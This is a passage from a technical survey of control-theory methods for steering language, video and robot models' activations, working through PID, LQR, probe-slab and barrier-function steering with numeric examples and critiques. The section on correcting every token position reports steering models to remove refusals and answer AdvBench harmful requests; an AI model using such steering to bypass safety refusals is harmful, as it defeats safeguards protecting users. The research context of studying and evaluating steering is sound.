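This is a proportional correction with gain 1 − ω and setpoint b / (1 − ω), applied to each coordinate separately. If the target examples vary less than the source examples in some coordinate, ω is below 1 and the map brings prompts closer together there. If they vary more, ω exceeds 1 and the feedback amplifies differences between prompts. Whether the feedback stabilises a coordinate is a by-product of fitting the map to the two sets of examples.

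### Setpoint-PID

Once the error is available during the run, nothing prevents a PID law from using it. Skifstad and colleagues built such a controller as a baseline and named it Setpoint-PID, or S-PID. They describe it as a simple PID controller that tracks the setpoint. Written out for layers, with α(k) = β*(k) − β(k) as the live error, the natural form of such a law is

u(k) = [K_p α(k) + K_i Σ_{j<k} α(j) + K_d (α(k) − α(k−1))] v(k)

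This resembles the control law of PID Steering, but each error is a single number computed for the current prompt. S-PID is a useful baseline because it shares its control law with PID Steering and its setpoint with the LQR controller. Neither comparison isolates a single difference, however. For example, S-PID differs from PID Steering both in measuring the live activation and in acting along one direction per layer.

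A proportional correction with a gain of 1 already reaches the target at every layer where it acts, so adding integral and derivative terms needs some justification. In the two-prompt example, each correction brings both prompts to 4, and neither term could improve on that.

As in PID Steering, the integral term can change the strength with which a prompt arrives at the next layer. Each layer lowers B from 4 to 3.2 and raises A from 4 to 4.2. To arrive at 4, B must leave the previous correction at about 4.89, because 0.9 × 4.89 − 0.4 = 4, and A must leave at about 3.78. A live integral term would eventually supply these standing corrections, +0.89 for B and −0.22 for A. An integral term computed on the training average would settle at +0.33 for both, which is too little for B and has the wrong sign for A.

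There is a second use for the integral term if the correction arrives late. In the model of a steered network that Skifstad and colleagues write down, the controller measures the activation at a layer's input and adds the correction to that layer's output. The feature has changed in between, so a gain of 1 no longer lands on the target. In the example, the strength then follows

β(k+1) = 0.9 β(k) + h + (4 − β(k))

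where h is 0.6 for A and −0.4 for B. A settles at 4.6 / 1.1, or 4.18, and B at 3.6 / 1.1, or 3.27. These are true steady-state errors under live feedback, and an integral term can remove them.

The integral term acts slowly, and at first it can push A in the wrong direction. In the earlier case, where the controller measures and corrects at the same point, suppose we add K_i = 0.1 to the gain of 1. The proportional term removes A's first error of 1 at once, but the integral sum still contains that error. When A reaches the second layer at 4.2, which is 0.2 above the target, the proportional term subtracts 0.2 but the integral term adds 0.1, so A ends up at 4.1. Starting the sum after the first correction would avoid this.

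The derivative term is harder to justify, because its usual purpose is to damp overshoot, and a correction applied without delay at a gain of 1 does not overshoot. With K_d = 0.1 and no integral term, B's error falls from 7 at the first layer to 0.8 at the second, so the derivative term contributes 0.1 × (0.8 − 7) = −0.62. This reduces the second correction from the needed 0.8 to 0.18, and B ends at 3.38. A derivative term could still help if the integral gain were large enough to cause overshoot, but reducing the integral gain would be simpler.

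The live measurement also takes time. On an RTX 4090 graphics card, Skifstad and colleagues measured 47.3 tokens per second for unsteered Llama-3-8B, 47.6 with activation addition and 34.5 with S-PID. A dot product per layer is very little arithmetic for a model of this size, so much of the slowdown may come from inefficient code.

### Which quantity the loop regulates

*Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) extends the same setpoint from language models to video models. It first projects the model's activations into a smaller space. It then defines the feature strength, the target λμ and the smallest correction there as above, and measures the error at every layer and every timestep of generation. The paper contrasts this method with the open-loop addition of a contrastive vector.

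*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a different measurement to steer models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. An earlier method set the coefficients of selected neurons to a constant α. The paper calls this open loop and argues that it often makes the robot fail at its task, because α doesn't adapt as the surroundings change. Its own controller measures the concept itself, such as height, at each timestep and subtracts the measurement from a target, such as twice the initial height. This error then determines a separate coefficient for each selected neuron.

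However, the earlier method was already closed loop by Skifstad and colleagues' definition. Replacing a neuron's coefficient m with α means adding α − m, which is a proportional correction with a gain of 1 and a setpoint of α. This correction holds the neuron at α whatever the input, just as ablation holds a feature at zero. The method is open loop only with respect to the robot's height, which it does not measure.

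The label "closed loop" means little unless it is clear which quantity the controller measures. Setpoint-PID measures β, the feature strength inside the model. If β is exactly at its setpoint, the error is zero and the proportional term makes no further correction, even if the model still writes something toxic.

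## Planning across layers with the linear quadratic regulator

A live setpoint controller corrects the error it measures at each layer without accounting for how later layers will transform that correction and the rest of the activation. Suppose a feature is 2 below its target. If each of the next three layers halves the error, only 0.25 will remain without any steering, so most of an immediate correction is unnecessary. If each layer instead multiplies the error by 1.5, it will grow to 6.75, so correcting it now takes a much smaller change than correcting it after those layers.

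Later layers can also change which steering direction is best. Suppose the feature direction is v = (1, 0) at two successive layers, and an activation change of (a, b) at the first becomes (0.5a + 2b, b) at the second. Adding (1, 0) at the first layer raises the feature's strength at the second by 0.5, while adding (0, 1) raises it by 2. A controller that considers one layer at a time would never add (0, 1), because that has no effect on the strength at the first layer.

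If the layers are roughly linear and their Jacobians are known, all the corrections can be planned together. The standard tool is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which dates from Rudolf Kalman's work in 1960.

### The cost and the backward recursion

Let e(k) be the error vector at layer k, the target activation minus the current one. If the controller reads the activation at a layer's input and adds u(k) to the layer's output, the linear model is

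e(k+1) = A(k) e(k) − u(k)

where A(k) is the layer's Jacobian. LQR finds the inputs that minimise

J = Σ_{k=1}^{T−1} [e(k)ᵀ Q e(k) + u(k)ᵀ R u(k)] + e(T)ᵀ Q_T e(T)

The matrix Q sets the penalty for an error along the way, Q_T the penalty for an error at the end, and R the penalty for intervening. In the simplest case, each matrix is a number times the identity matrix, and J is a weighted sum of squared lengths.

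The optimal input turns out to be proportional to the current error, u(k) = K(k) e(k), with a different gain matrix K(k) at each layer. The gains come from working backwards. Write eᵀS(k)e for the lowest cost still achievable from layer k onwards if the error there is e. At the end nothing remains to decide, so S(T) = Q_T. For each earlier layer,

K(k) = (S(k+1) + R)⁻¹ S(k+1) A(k)

S(k) = Q + A(k)ᵀ S(k+1) (A(k) − K(k))

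This is the Riccati recursion. It runs backwards because the value of a correction depends on all the layers after it, which S(k+1) summarises.

### Two decisions worked by hand

Let the error be a single number, with A = Q = R = 1, a final cost of 1 and two decisions. Then S(3) = 1, and

K(2) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

S(2) = 1 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5

K(1) = 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6

The controller therefore corrects an error of 1 by 0.6, which leaves 0.4, and then by 0.2, which leaves 0.2. The total cost is 1 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 1.6. Cancelling the whole error at once would cost 2, and doing nothing would cost 3. The first gain is larger because the first correction reduces the error at two later points, while the second reduces it at only one.

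Raising R to 10 shrinks the gains to about 0.16 and 0.09. The error then falls only from 1 to 0.84 and then 0.76, so about three-quarters of it remains at the end. With a positive R, an LQR controller stops short of the setpoint, at the point where reducing the error further would add more to the control penalty than it would remove from the error penalty.

The regulator plans ahead, so changing only the second layer also changes the first gain. With R back at 1, the first gain rises from 0.6 to 0.75 if the second layer doubles errors, and falls to about 0.5 if it shrinks them to a fifth.

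In the two-dimensional example, suppose all three cost matrices equal the identity and the preceding layer passes errors on unchanged. For an error of (1, 0), the planned correction is about (0.52, 0.05). It includes a small change in the second coordinate, which the next layer amplifies. The change is small because it also moves the second coordinate off its own target, and an identity cost matrix penalizes that error as heavily as an error in the feature.

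### Activation-LQR step by step

Skifstad and colleagues apply this recursion to language models under the name Activation-LQR. Most of the work happens before the model reads a prompt:

1. Compute v(k) and μ(k) at every layer, as for the setpoint correction.
2. Take the average target activation at each layer as a representative trajectory, and compute each layer's Jacobian A(k) at that point with no steering applied.
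3. Choose Q, R and Q_T, run the Riccati recursion from the last layer to the first, and store the gains K(k).
4. Choose λ, which sets the target strengths β*(k) = λμ(k).

While the model generates text, the controller measures the feature strength at every layer and adds

u(k) = (β*(k) − v(k)ᵀz(k)) K(k) v(k)

to the last token's activation at the layer's output. It does this afresh in the pass for each new token. The plan covers a single pass, so it doesn't anticipate how the token chosen now will affect later ones.

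The controller uses the same gains for every prompt. This is reasonable only if a layer's Jacobian changes little from one prompt to another, and Skifstad and colleagues report substantial alignment between Jacobians sampled at the same layer.

The vector K(k)v(k) does not depend on the current prompt, so at run time the method measures one number, subtracts it from a target and multiplies a fixed vector by the result. This is proportional feedback along a direction fixed in advance, like the setpoint correction, which has a gain of 1. LQR determines the direction, which is no longer v(k), and the size of the gain, which the user would otherwise tune at each layer or set to one value for all layers.

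### How far this differs from the plain setpoint correction

The last decision is the easiest to examine. Suppose Q_T and R are the numbers q and ρ times the identity matrix. The recursion gives K = q/(q + ρ) A, so for a feature error α the controller adds

u = q/(q + ρ) × α A v

Adding αv to the layer's input would change its output by approximately αAv. The last correction in Activation-LQR is therefore the ordinary setpoint correction, carried through one layer and multiplied by a constant below 1.

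At earlier layers, the constant becomes the matrix (S(k+1) + R)⁻¹S(k+1), which scales the correction by different amounts in different directions. In a principal direction of S(k+1) where a unit error has a penalty of s, the matrix keeps a fraction s/(s + ρ) of the correction. This fraction is larger in directions that later layers amplify, because s is larger there.

When ρ is very small, however, every share is close to 1, so K(k) is nearly equal to A(k) and the later layers have almost no effect on it. Planning matters only when interventions are penalized heavily compared with errors. The one-number example shows the same pattern, with the two gains differing by a factor of 1.2 at R = 1 and nearly 1.8 at R = 10.

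This suggests a simple baseline that adds a constant multiple of αA(k)v(k) at each layer. It would account for the current layer's transformation without planning, and if it did as well as Activation-LQR, the Riccati recursion would be unnecessary. Skifstad and colleagues instead compare Activation-LQR with Setpoint-PID, which differs from it in both direction and control law.

#### Optimal for a slightly different problem

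The LQR solution is optimal for driving the whole activation towards a fixed trajectory. Activation-LQR applies the LQR gains to a different error, the distance at each layer to the nearest activation with the desired feature strength, which depends on the prompt. This calculation ignores any error that the previous correction left perpendicular to v(k), although the recursion penalized it. The target strengths at successive layers may also be inconsistent with each other, because λμ(k) comes from averages and not from passing one target activation through the network.

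So the inputs don't exactly minimise J, even if every layer is linear. Skifstad and colleagues describe their policies as approximately optimal and derive a bound on the tracking error.

#### The steady-state error returns

Because the law is proportional, it also leaves a steady-state error. For prompts A and B from the earlier example, with Q = R = 1, the LQR gain in a long stack of layers settles at about 0.54, and the strengths settle at 4.31 and 2.75 instead of the target of 4. A gain of 1 with the same delayed correction came closer, at 4.18 and 3.27.

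This may be why Setpoint-PID reduced toxicity more than Activation-LQR in most tests at the same moderate λ. Skifstad and colleagues offer a similar explanation: Activation-LQR also limits the size of the intervention, which brings little benefit when the target is easy to reach. The comparison also means that λ = 1 is a different strength in each method.

A higher λ can compensate for a low gain, but the corrections then vary less between prompts. At the first layer, where prompts A and B have strengths of 3 and −3, a gain of 1 with λ = 1 gave corrections of 1 and 7. A gain of 0.1 with λ = 10, which raises the target to 40, gives corrections of 3.7 and 4.3. The average correction is 4 in both cases, but the second controller corrects the two prompts almost equally. As R and λ rise together, Activation-LQR approaches activation addition along K(k)v(k) and gradually loses the feedback that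 was meant to distinguish it.

### Memory, speed and tuning

Computing the Jacobians is the most demanding step. If a model's activations have d numbers, each Jacobian has d² entries. Computing them directly for Qwen2.5-14B took 13 GB of graphics memory on top of the model's 26 GB. Skifstad and colleagues reduced this with Jacobian-vector products, which find the effect of one input direction at a time. They also loaded the model in a more compact form, so it took 13.6 GB and the Jacobian computation another 4 GB, which fits on a consumer graphics card. They report that computing the Jacobians typically increases memory use by about 30%, though for Llama-3.1-70B the increase was closer to 70% (28.3 GB on top of 40.7 GB).

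The recursion requires work proportional to the number of layers times d³, so doubling d multiplies the work by eight. The recursion has to run only once for each choice of Q, R and Q_T.

The stored gains also take up memory during generation:

| Model | Model memory | Gains K(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 9.6 GB | 2.0 GB |
| Qwen 14B | 17.3 GB | 4.7 GB |
| Qwen 32B | 27.9 GB | 6.2 GB |

Much of this seems avoidable, because the online law uses K(k) only in the product K(k)v(k), which is one vector per layer. For Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, these vectors total about 131,000 numbers, or roughly half a megabyte. Steering a new feature requires the full matrices again, but they can stay on disk until then.

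Storing the products would also avoid a matrix multiplication at every layer, though the speedup might be modest. Llama-3-8B generated 33.9 tokens per second with Activation-LQR, barely fewer than with Setpoint-PID, which has no gain matrices.

The user still has to choose Q, R, Q_T and λ. Multiplying all three cost matrices by the same number leaves the gains unchanged, so if each matrix is a single number times the identity, only two ratios between those numbers matter. With λ, that makes three settings, the same number as in PID Steering.

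Skifstad and colleagues tuned the cost parameters by sweeping values on the toxicity task. Toxicity fell as Q rose at every value of λ, and reached zero at λ = 2.5. The share of distinct words in the output also fell quickly, and many settings were useless because the text became incoherent. Raising Q_T had a similar but weaker effect. They looked for a combination that worked well over all reasonable values of λ, so that they could then control steering strength with λ alone, and reused it for truthfulness and for steering towards concepts. They still list sensitivity to these parameters as a limitation and call for automated tuning. LQR replaces the search for a gain with a search for cost parameters, and the theory does not determine how to weight squared activation error against squared intervention.

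### Correcting every token position

Activation-LQR steers only the last token, which was not enough to jailbreak the models. Skifstad and colleagues steered instruction-tuned models towards answering 104 harmful requests from AdvBench. They counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, and used a classifier to judge whether the model had provided the requested content.

On Gemma-2-9B, steering removed every refusal, but only 15 of the 104 attempts succeeded. When an attempt failed, the model neither refused nor addressed the request, a result called "benign non-refusal".

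Their variant, Activation-LQR+, measures the feature strength separately at every token position and applies the same gain matrix K(k) to each error. Successes rose from 15 to 80 on Gemma-2-9B and from 72 to 101 on Qwen2.5-14B. The variant gained little on the other tasks and made the text less fluent, so the last-token version remained the default there.

Skifstad and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better representation of the feature rather than to the control method. The last token's activation apparently represents "not refusing" and "complying" as related but distinct, so a controller that regulates the first has no error signal for the second. Better planning across layers wouldn't have helped, because the missing information was at other token positions.

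### Text-to-video models

A text-to-video model starts from random noise and removes it in several steps, each a full pass through a transformer. Its activations are far larger than a language model's because they cover every patch of every frame. For a 41-frame clip from the open model Wan2.1-14B, an activation contains about 88 million numbers, and one full Jacobian would take up more than 30 petabytes.

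*Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* avoids this by planning in a much smaller space. Its method, LA-LQR (latent activation LQR), compares activations on 20 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the unwanted feature. It finds the 64 directions that account for most of the differences and ignores everything perpendicular to them. Each Jacobian shrinks to a 64 × 64 matrix, which the method computes with Jacobian-vector products, without forming the full Jacobian. Storing the directions still takes a lot of memory, since one set of 64 contains 5.6 billion numbers, or about 11 GB at 16-bit precision.

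LA-LQR also measures in one place and acts in another. It measures the feature in the video activations but corrects it through the text, by adding one vector to the embedding of every prompt token. The video layers read these embeddings at each pass. The linear model therefore needs a second matrix B(k), which translates a change in the text into a change in the video:

e(k+1) = A(k) e(k) − B(k) u(k)

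Steering the video activations directly worked too, but it was more likely to cause visual artefacts.

The plan covers all four denoising steps as one chain of layers, so a correction in the first step accounts for its effects in the last. At run time, the control law is still a feature error times a precomputed vector.

The main test used prompts from five categories of T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark of requests for unsafe videos. GPT-4o judged whether each video contained the unwanted content. The average violation rate was 36.9% without steering and 14.6% with LA-LQR. It was 26.1% with SAFREE, the best of three rival methods, which removes harmful directions from the prompt's embedding. Most of LA-LQR's reduction came from pornography (50% to 9.5%), copyrighted material (71% to 37%) and gore (42% to 14%). For dangerous actions, the drop from 10.9% to 7.3% was smaller than the standard error.

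The steered videos also differed more from the originals than the other methods' videos did. GPT-4o described each video before and after steering, and the similarity of the two descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.67 for SAFREE and about 0.8 for the other two methods. The paper's explanation is that removing harmful content requires larger changes. Some loss is unavoidable, since a video without gore can't fully match one with it. But the score for gore was only 0.41, compared with 0.69 for SAFREE, and determining how much of that loss was necessary would require comparing the methods at equal violation rates.

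None of the baselines is a proportional controller acting on the same 64 directions, so the result supports the method as a whole but gives little evidence about whether planning helps. The settings don't seem to carry over between models. On Wan2.1, R was between 50,000 and 75,000 and λ was between 1 and 3, but on HunyuanVideo, R was 250 and λ was 5.

### World action models for robots

A world action model predicts both what a robot's cameras will see next and how the robot should move. Such models often fail when conditions differ from those in training. In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) tried to make them more robust to a shifted camera, an unusual starting position of the gripper, and noise in the images. The "feature" is the difference between activations under normal and disturbed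 conditions or, for the gripper, between activations in successful and failed attempts.

Their controller, WA-LQR, also works with 64 directions, but it plans each denoising step separately instead of chaining them. It also makes intervention more expensive as the task goes on. A robot executes its movements in short batches called action chunks, and for chunk τ the cost is

r(τ) = min(R_final, R_init exp(τ/τ_R))

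so the steering is strongest at the start and fades to almost nothing once r(τ) reaches R_final. The constant τ_R sets how quickly this happens.

The main test used Cosmos-Policy, a model with 2 billion parameters, on simulated household tasks from the LIBERO-10 benchmark. For each kind of disturbance, Hong and colleagues computed the directions and matrices on one task and used them on that task and four others, with 30 trials per task. They chose groups of tasks whose activations appeared to represent the disturbance in the same way. The success rates were:

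| Disturbance | Unsteered | Activation addition | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so no gap between the two steering methods reaches two standard errors. Averaged over the three disturbances, WA-LQR succeeded in 63.6% of trials and activation addition in 60.0%. Hong and colleagues suspect that activation addition did better on noise because clean and noisy inputs are so easy to separate that a fixed vector is enough.

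Activation addition needed careful tuning. Under image noise, its success rate was 51% at a strength of 0.05, 67% at 0.1, 33% at 0.15 and zero at 0.2. Hong and colleagues present this as an argument for feedback, which can reduce the correction as the activation approaches its target. However, the sweep covers only activation addition, and the settings for WA-LQR also came from a search. Activation addition also applies its vector at full strength to every chunk, while WA-LQR gradually reduces its steering. Testing activation addition with the same fading schedule would separate the benefit of feedback from that of steering less as the task proceeds.

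Feedback appeared to limit the damage when the direction was poor. In LingBot-VA, another world action model, clean and disturbed activations were hard to separate. Activation addition lowered success under image noise from 59% to 38%, whereas WA-LQR lowered it only to 56%. On the other two disturbances, WA-LQR raised success by three points, which is within the standard error. A controller with a small gain would also have little effect either way, so these figures alone can't show that the live measurement was responsible.

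## Keeping activations in an allowed region and correcting token by token

PID Steering, Setpoint-PID and Activation-LQR all push the activation towards a target value, but for many purposes a limit describes the aim better. Someone who wants a less toxic model usually wants to keep toxicity below some level, not at an exact one, and an activation already below that level needs no correction. Similarly, a thermostat can heat below 19°C, cool above 23°C and do nothing in between. Control engineers call this inactive range a dead band.

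The three controllers also restart at every token, without tracking earlier errors or predicting what text will follow. Other methods treat each generated token as a time step, which gives them hundreds of steps instead of a few dozen.

### LiSeCo's allowed region

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, define the allowed region with a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates a property of the text from an activation x:

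f(x) = ν(wᵀx)

The vector w contains the probe's weights, and ν is an increasing function. For toxicity, ν is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so f(x) is an estimated probability that the text is toxic. The user chooses a lower and an upper limit, α_min and α_max, and the allowed region contains every activation whose score lies between them. Since ν is increasing, this is the same as

ν⁻¹(α_min) ≤ wᵀx ≤ ν⁻¹(α_max)

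which describes a slab between two parallel planes.

Suppose the score is too high, and write c for ν⁻¹(α_max). The smallest change θ that brings the activation to the edge of the region is the setpoint correction, with w/‖w‖ as the feature direction and c/‖w‖ as the target strength:

θ = (c − wᵀx) / ‖w‖² × w

If the score is too low, the same formula applies with α_min. Inside the region, θ is zero.

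For example, let w = (3, 4) and x = (1, −0.5). Then wᵀx = 1, and the probe's score is 0.73. If the upper limit is 0.1, c is ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, and the correction is −3.20/25 × (3, 4), or about (−0.38, −0.51). This lowers wᵀx to −2.20 and the score to 0.1. (The appendix of *LiSeCo* prints ν where the main text has ν⁻¹. In this example, the appendix version would stop at a score of 0.63.)

If the two limits are equal, the dead band disappears and LiSeCo becomes an ordinary setpoint correction. LiSeCo's limits are easier to interpret than the target λμ used by Skifstad and colleagues, because they are scores on a scale the probe learned from labelled text.

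Cheng and Amo Alonso also consider the reverse problem, in which the user fixes the length of the change and minimizes the score. The optimal solution is activation addition with a constant strength, which moves every activation by that length directly against w. Feedback is needed when the user instead sets a limit on the score.

### What the guarantee covers

After the correction, the probe's score lies within the limits at every steered layer, for any prompt. This follows from the algebra, so it holds however accurate the probe is, even if it was trained on random labels. Cheng and Amo Alonso tried a series of narrow ranges between 0 and 1, and the corrected activations scored within each range. Because the formula guarantees this result, the test confirms only that the code works.

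They also say the guarantee would extend to text if, for every possible activation, the probe's score equaled the score an external classifier gives the model's output, but they acknowledge that this rarely holds. The remaining layers and the classifier together would have to behave like one linear probe, including at activations that occur only because of steering. In the middle layers, the probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity and just over 80% for sentiment, so the condition fails even on ordinary text.

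The main experiments used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained a toxicity probe and a sentiment probe for each layer, using about 24,000 texts for each attribute, and steered every layer from the eighth on. As they lowered the limit, the share of toxic or negative continuations fell steadily, but even extreme limits did not eliminate them.

Steering from English to Spanish worked better. The limit on the probe's score for English was 0.005, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that the output was Spanish:

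| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Program code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Gemma often switched to French or Portuguese instead. The probe had learned only to tell English from Spanish, so French text may well satisfy a limit on "English".

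The choice of layers also affected the results, although the guarantee is the same for any layer. On Llama-3-8B, the average probability of Spanish was 0.987 when LiSeCo steered from the eighth layer on, 0.78 when it steered only the middle layer and 0.40 when it steered only the last. With only the last layer steered, the activation satisfies the limit just before the model converts it into token probabilities, yet the text is often not Spanish. Steering all layers kept the probability at 0.987 but raised the perplexity from 11.0 to 21.5.

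LiSeCo was also less effective when the prompt already had the unwanted property. Gemma, for instance, needed several tokens to switch from English to another language. LiSeCo corrects the activation of the token being generated, but the earlier English words remain in the model's context. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore recommend the method for preventing unwanted text rather than for recovering from it.

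### RE-Control and its value function

A forecast of how the response will end would make prevention easier. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a small network to make this forecast. Their method, RE-Control, treats each generated token as a time step. The state consists of the model's stored information about earlier tokens and its output for the next one. The sampled token acts as random noise.

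The network estimates a value function V, the total reward expected from a state onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s_t) = E[r(s_t) + V(s_{t+1})]

Here r is the reward at one step, and E is the average over the tokens the model might sample. If the only reward is a score for the finished response, V is the average score of the responses that could still follow.

The value network has only two or three layers, and the language model's own weights do not change. During generation, RE-Control moves the hidden state uphill on V, repeating this step a set number of times:

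x ← x + η ∇V(x)

A small step size η and few steps keep the text close to what the model would have written anyway.

RE-Control's value function V is a nonlinear network, so the direction and size of the change depend on the current state. If V were linear, its gradient would be a constant vector w, and n steps would add nηw to every activation, which is activation addition with a strength of nη. Even with a nonlinear V, there is no setpoint at which the correction stops, and the user still has to choose η and n. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) trains the value function on human preferences and reports consistently better results than RE-Control, but it lists this tuning as a limitation because good settings may vary across domains.

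RE-Control avoids fine-tuning but makes generation slower. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) reports an average of 5.8 seconds per response from Llama2-7B with RE-Control. The paper's own method, which also uses a value network but needs no gradients, took 0.9 seconds.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function h is positive inside the allowed region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The controller limits how quickly h may fall from one step to the next:

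h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

For a car approaching a wall, h could be the remaining distance. With γ = 0.3, the car may cover at most 30% of that distance each second. A car 10 metres away must still be at least 7 metres away after one second and at least 4.9 metres away after two, so it never hits the wall. If the state starts outside the region, the same condition brings it back gradually. For example, if h is −1, it must rise to at least −0.7 at the next step.

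LiSeCo corresponds to γ = 1, which permits any movement that ends inside the region. A smaller γ makes the controller slow the activation's approach to the edge.

To find the smallest correction, approximate h near x by a linear function. Raising h by an amount b then takes

u = b ∇h(x) / ‖∇h(x)‖²

which is LiSeCo's formula with the gradient in place of w. For a linear h the result is exact, but with a curved edge it can fall short. Let h(x) = 4 − x², so that x must lie between −2 and 2, and start at x = 3. There h is −5 and its slope is −6, so the formula moves x to 2.17, where h is still −0.69. A guarantee would require repeated corrections or a safety margin.

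*BarrierSteer* (2026) uses curved barriers of this kind. The method runs a language model on pairs of queries and responses, collects the hidden states and trains nonlinear classifiers on them. The classifiers' decision functions define the allowed region, and a closed-form update steers the activation into it. The method can also combine separately trained classifiers. BarrierSteer builds on SaP (Chen, As and Krause, 2025), which uses a region with flat faces, like a slab but with more than two faces.

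ODESteer, presented at ICLR 2026, uses a barrier function h to choose the steering direction. The value of h at an activation is the logarithm of how common such activations are among examples with the wanted property, divided by how common they are among examples without it. ODESteer follows the gradient of h in several small steps and recomputes the direction after each one, much as RE-Control does with predicted reward. Activation addition is the same procedure with a single step.

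The extra steps don't always help. If both groups of activations are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, h is linear and its gradient is a multiple of the difference in means. Many small steps then add up to one large step along the usual steering vector. ODESteer can improve on activation addition only when the two groups differ in shape as well as position.

### Reachable sets

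A state can be well inside the allowed region and still be heading out of it. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall cannot brake in time to avoid hitting it. In control engineering, the backward reachable tube is the set of states from which failure follows within a given time, whatever the controller does.

Karnik and Bansal apply this idea to offensive text in a method called BRT-Align:

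1. A classifier trained on tweets estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive. Subtracting this from 0.5 gives a safety margin, which is negative for offensive text.
2. The value V of a state is the lowest margin from that token to the end of the response.
3. A two-layer network learns to predict V from the last token's activation at layer 20.
4. During generation, the method does nothing while the predicted V is above a threshold. Otherwise it samples small random changes to the activation, up to a maximum length, and adds the one with the highest predicted V.

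If the margins of a four-token response are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the values are −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.1, so the warning is present from the first token. One version, RL-BRT-Align, learns these values, each of which is the lowest margin from that token onward. The other, SAMPLE-BRT-Align, gives every token the margin of the finished response, which is 0.1 here, so it would treat the whole response as safe.

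In BRT-Align, Karnik and Bansal depart from the textbook definition by computing V for the model without steering, so a negative V means that the response will turn offensive if nobody intervenes. This makes V useful for deciding when to steer, because in the textbook tube no correction would help. But it also removes the guarantee, since V does not indicate whether any permitted change leads to safety. Choosing the change with the highest predicted value also favours changes whose value the network overestimates.

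The forecast can't be exact either, because the next activation depends on everything the model has stored about earlier tokens, while the network receives only one activation from one layer. Two texts could produce nearly the same activation at that layer and continue differently.

On Llama2-7B, RL-BRT-Align recognised 98.5% of unsafe responses and 75% of safe ones. About 14% of the model's unsteered responses on the BeaverTails test set were offensive. At that rate, 1,000 responses would trigger about 139 correct warnings and 215 false ones. The filter is designed to leave harmless text alone, but it would steer about a fifth of all responses unnecessarily. On average, warnings came 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful text.

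Karnik and Bansal tested the steering on prompts that had led to offensive responses. RL-BRT-Align made between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of the responses inoffensive, compared with 17% to 48% for RE-Control and 12% to 40% for SaP. RE-Control's results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points on Llama2-7B.

The classifier that supplied the training labels also judged the steered responses, so some of the improvement may be specific to that classifier. Steered responses can also be inoffensive but nonsensical. One asked how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Karnik and Bansal measure coherence by the similarity between prompt and response, which was 0.52 on Llama2-7B with RL-BRT-Align and 0.60 with RE-Control.

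### PID control from token to token

BRT-Align is either on or off at any given token. A PID controller can adjust the strength gradually, as *Closing the Loop* does for a model that generates music as a sequence of notes. The method steers a single layer through a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features, of which only the 128 largest survive at each step. At every generated step t, it averages the 32 features that matter most for the wanted property, subtracts the average from a setpoint and computes a new strength:

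λ(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i I(t−1) + K_d (e(t) − e(t−1))

The setpoint rises smoothly from zero to its final value over 64 steps. The strength λ must stay between 0 and 3, and the accumulated error I between −10 and 10. The limit on I is a standard protection against the kind of overshoot seen with the heater.

The integral term is meant to raise small interventions above the autoencoder's cut-off. Across 40 pieces, the controller raised the average pitch from 68.8 to 72.7 semitones with an average λ of 1.15, while a constant λ of 3 raised it to 72.3. On a standard distance measure, the controller's output was about 5% closer to real music than the constant-λ output, but both were further from it than the unsteered output. The controller took about 0.2 milliseconds of each step, which lasted nearly 10 milliseconds.

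However, the integral term does not seem to have worked as intended. For pitch, K_i was 0.05 and I was limited to 10, so the term could add at most 0.5 to λ. Since K_p was 1 and λ settled near 1.15, the remaining error was at least 0.65, or about a third of the setpoint of 2. An integral term is supposed to remove this steady-state error. Adding the term to a proportional controller raised the average λ from 0.66 to 1.14. This increase of 0.47 is so close to the maximum of 0.5 that the term was probably at its limit for most of each piece. A proportional controller with a constant 0.5 added might have done as well.

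The cut-off is also less abrupt than the paper's explanation suggests. One of the paper's baselines searched at every step for the smallest λ that lifted at least one relevant feature above the cut-off, and this λ averaged 0.01. In another test, a constant λ of 0.5 lengthened the notes from 8.0 to 12.3 ticks (a unit of musical time). Features apparently cross the cut-off one after another, so a small λ has a weak effect rather than none.

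A constant λ of 3 is a weak baseline for a controller whose λ averages about 1. *Closing the Loop* includes a fairer comparison for note length. A constant λ of 1 produced notes of 21.2 ticks, and 91% of the notes fitted a common scale. The controller, with about the same average strength, reached 18.9 ticks and 85%. For pitch, the paper reports no constant λ near 1.15. The controller does better there on the paper's score for lost musical quality, by 0.45 to 0.64 (lower is better), but that score ranged from 0.07 to 3.54 across tests of the controller with nominally the same settings.

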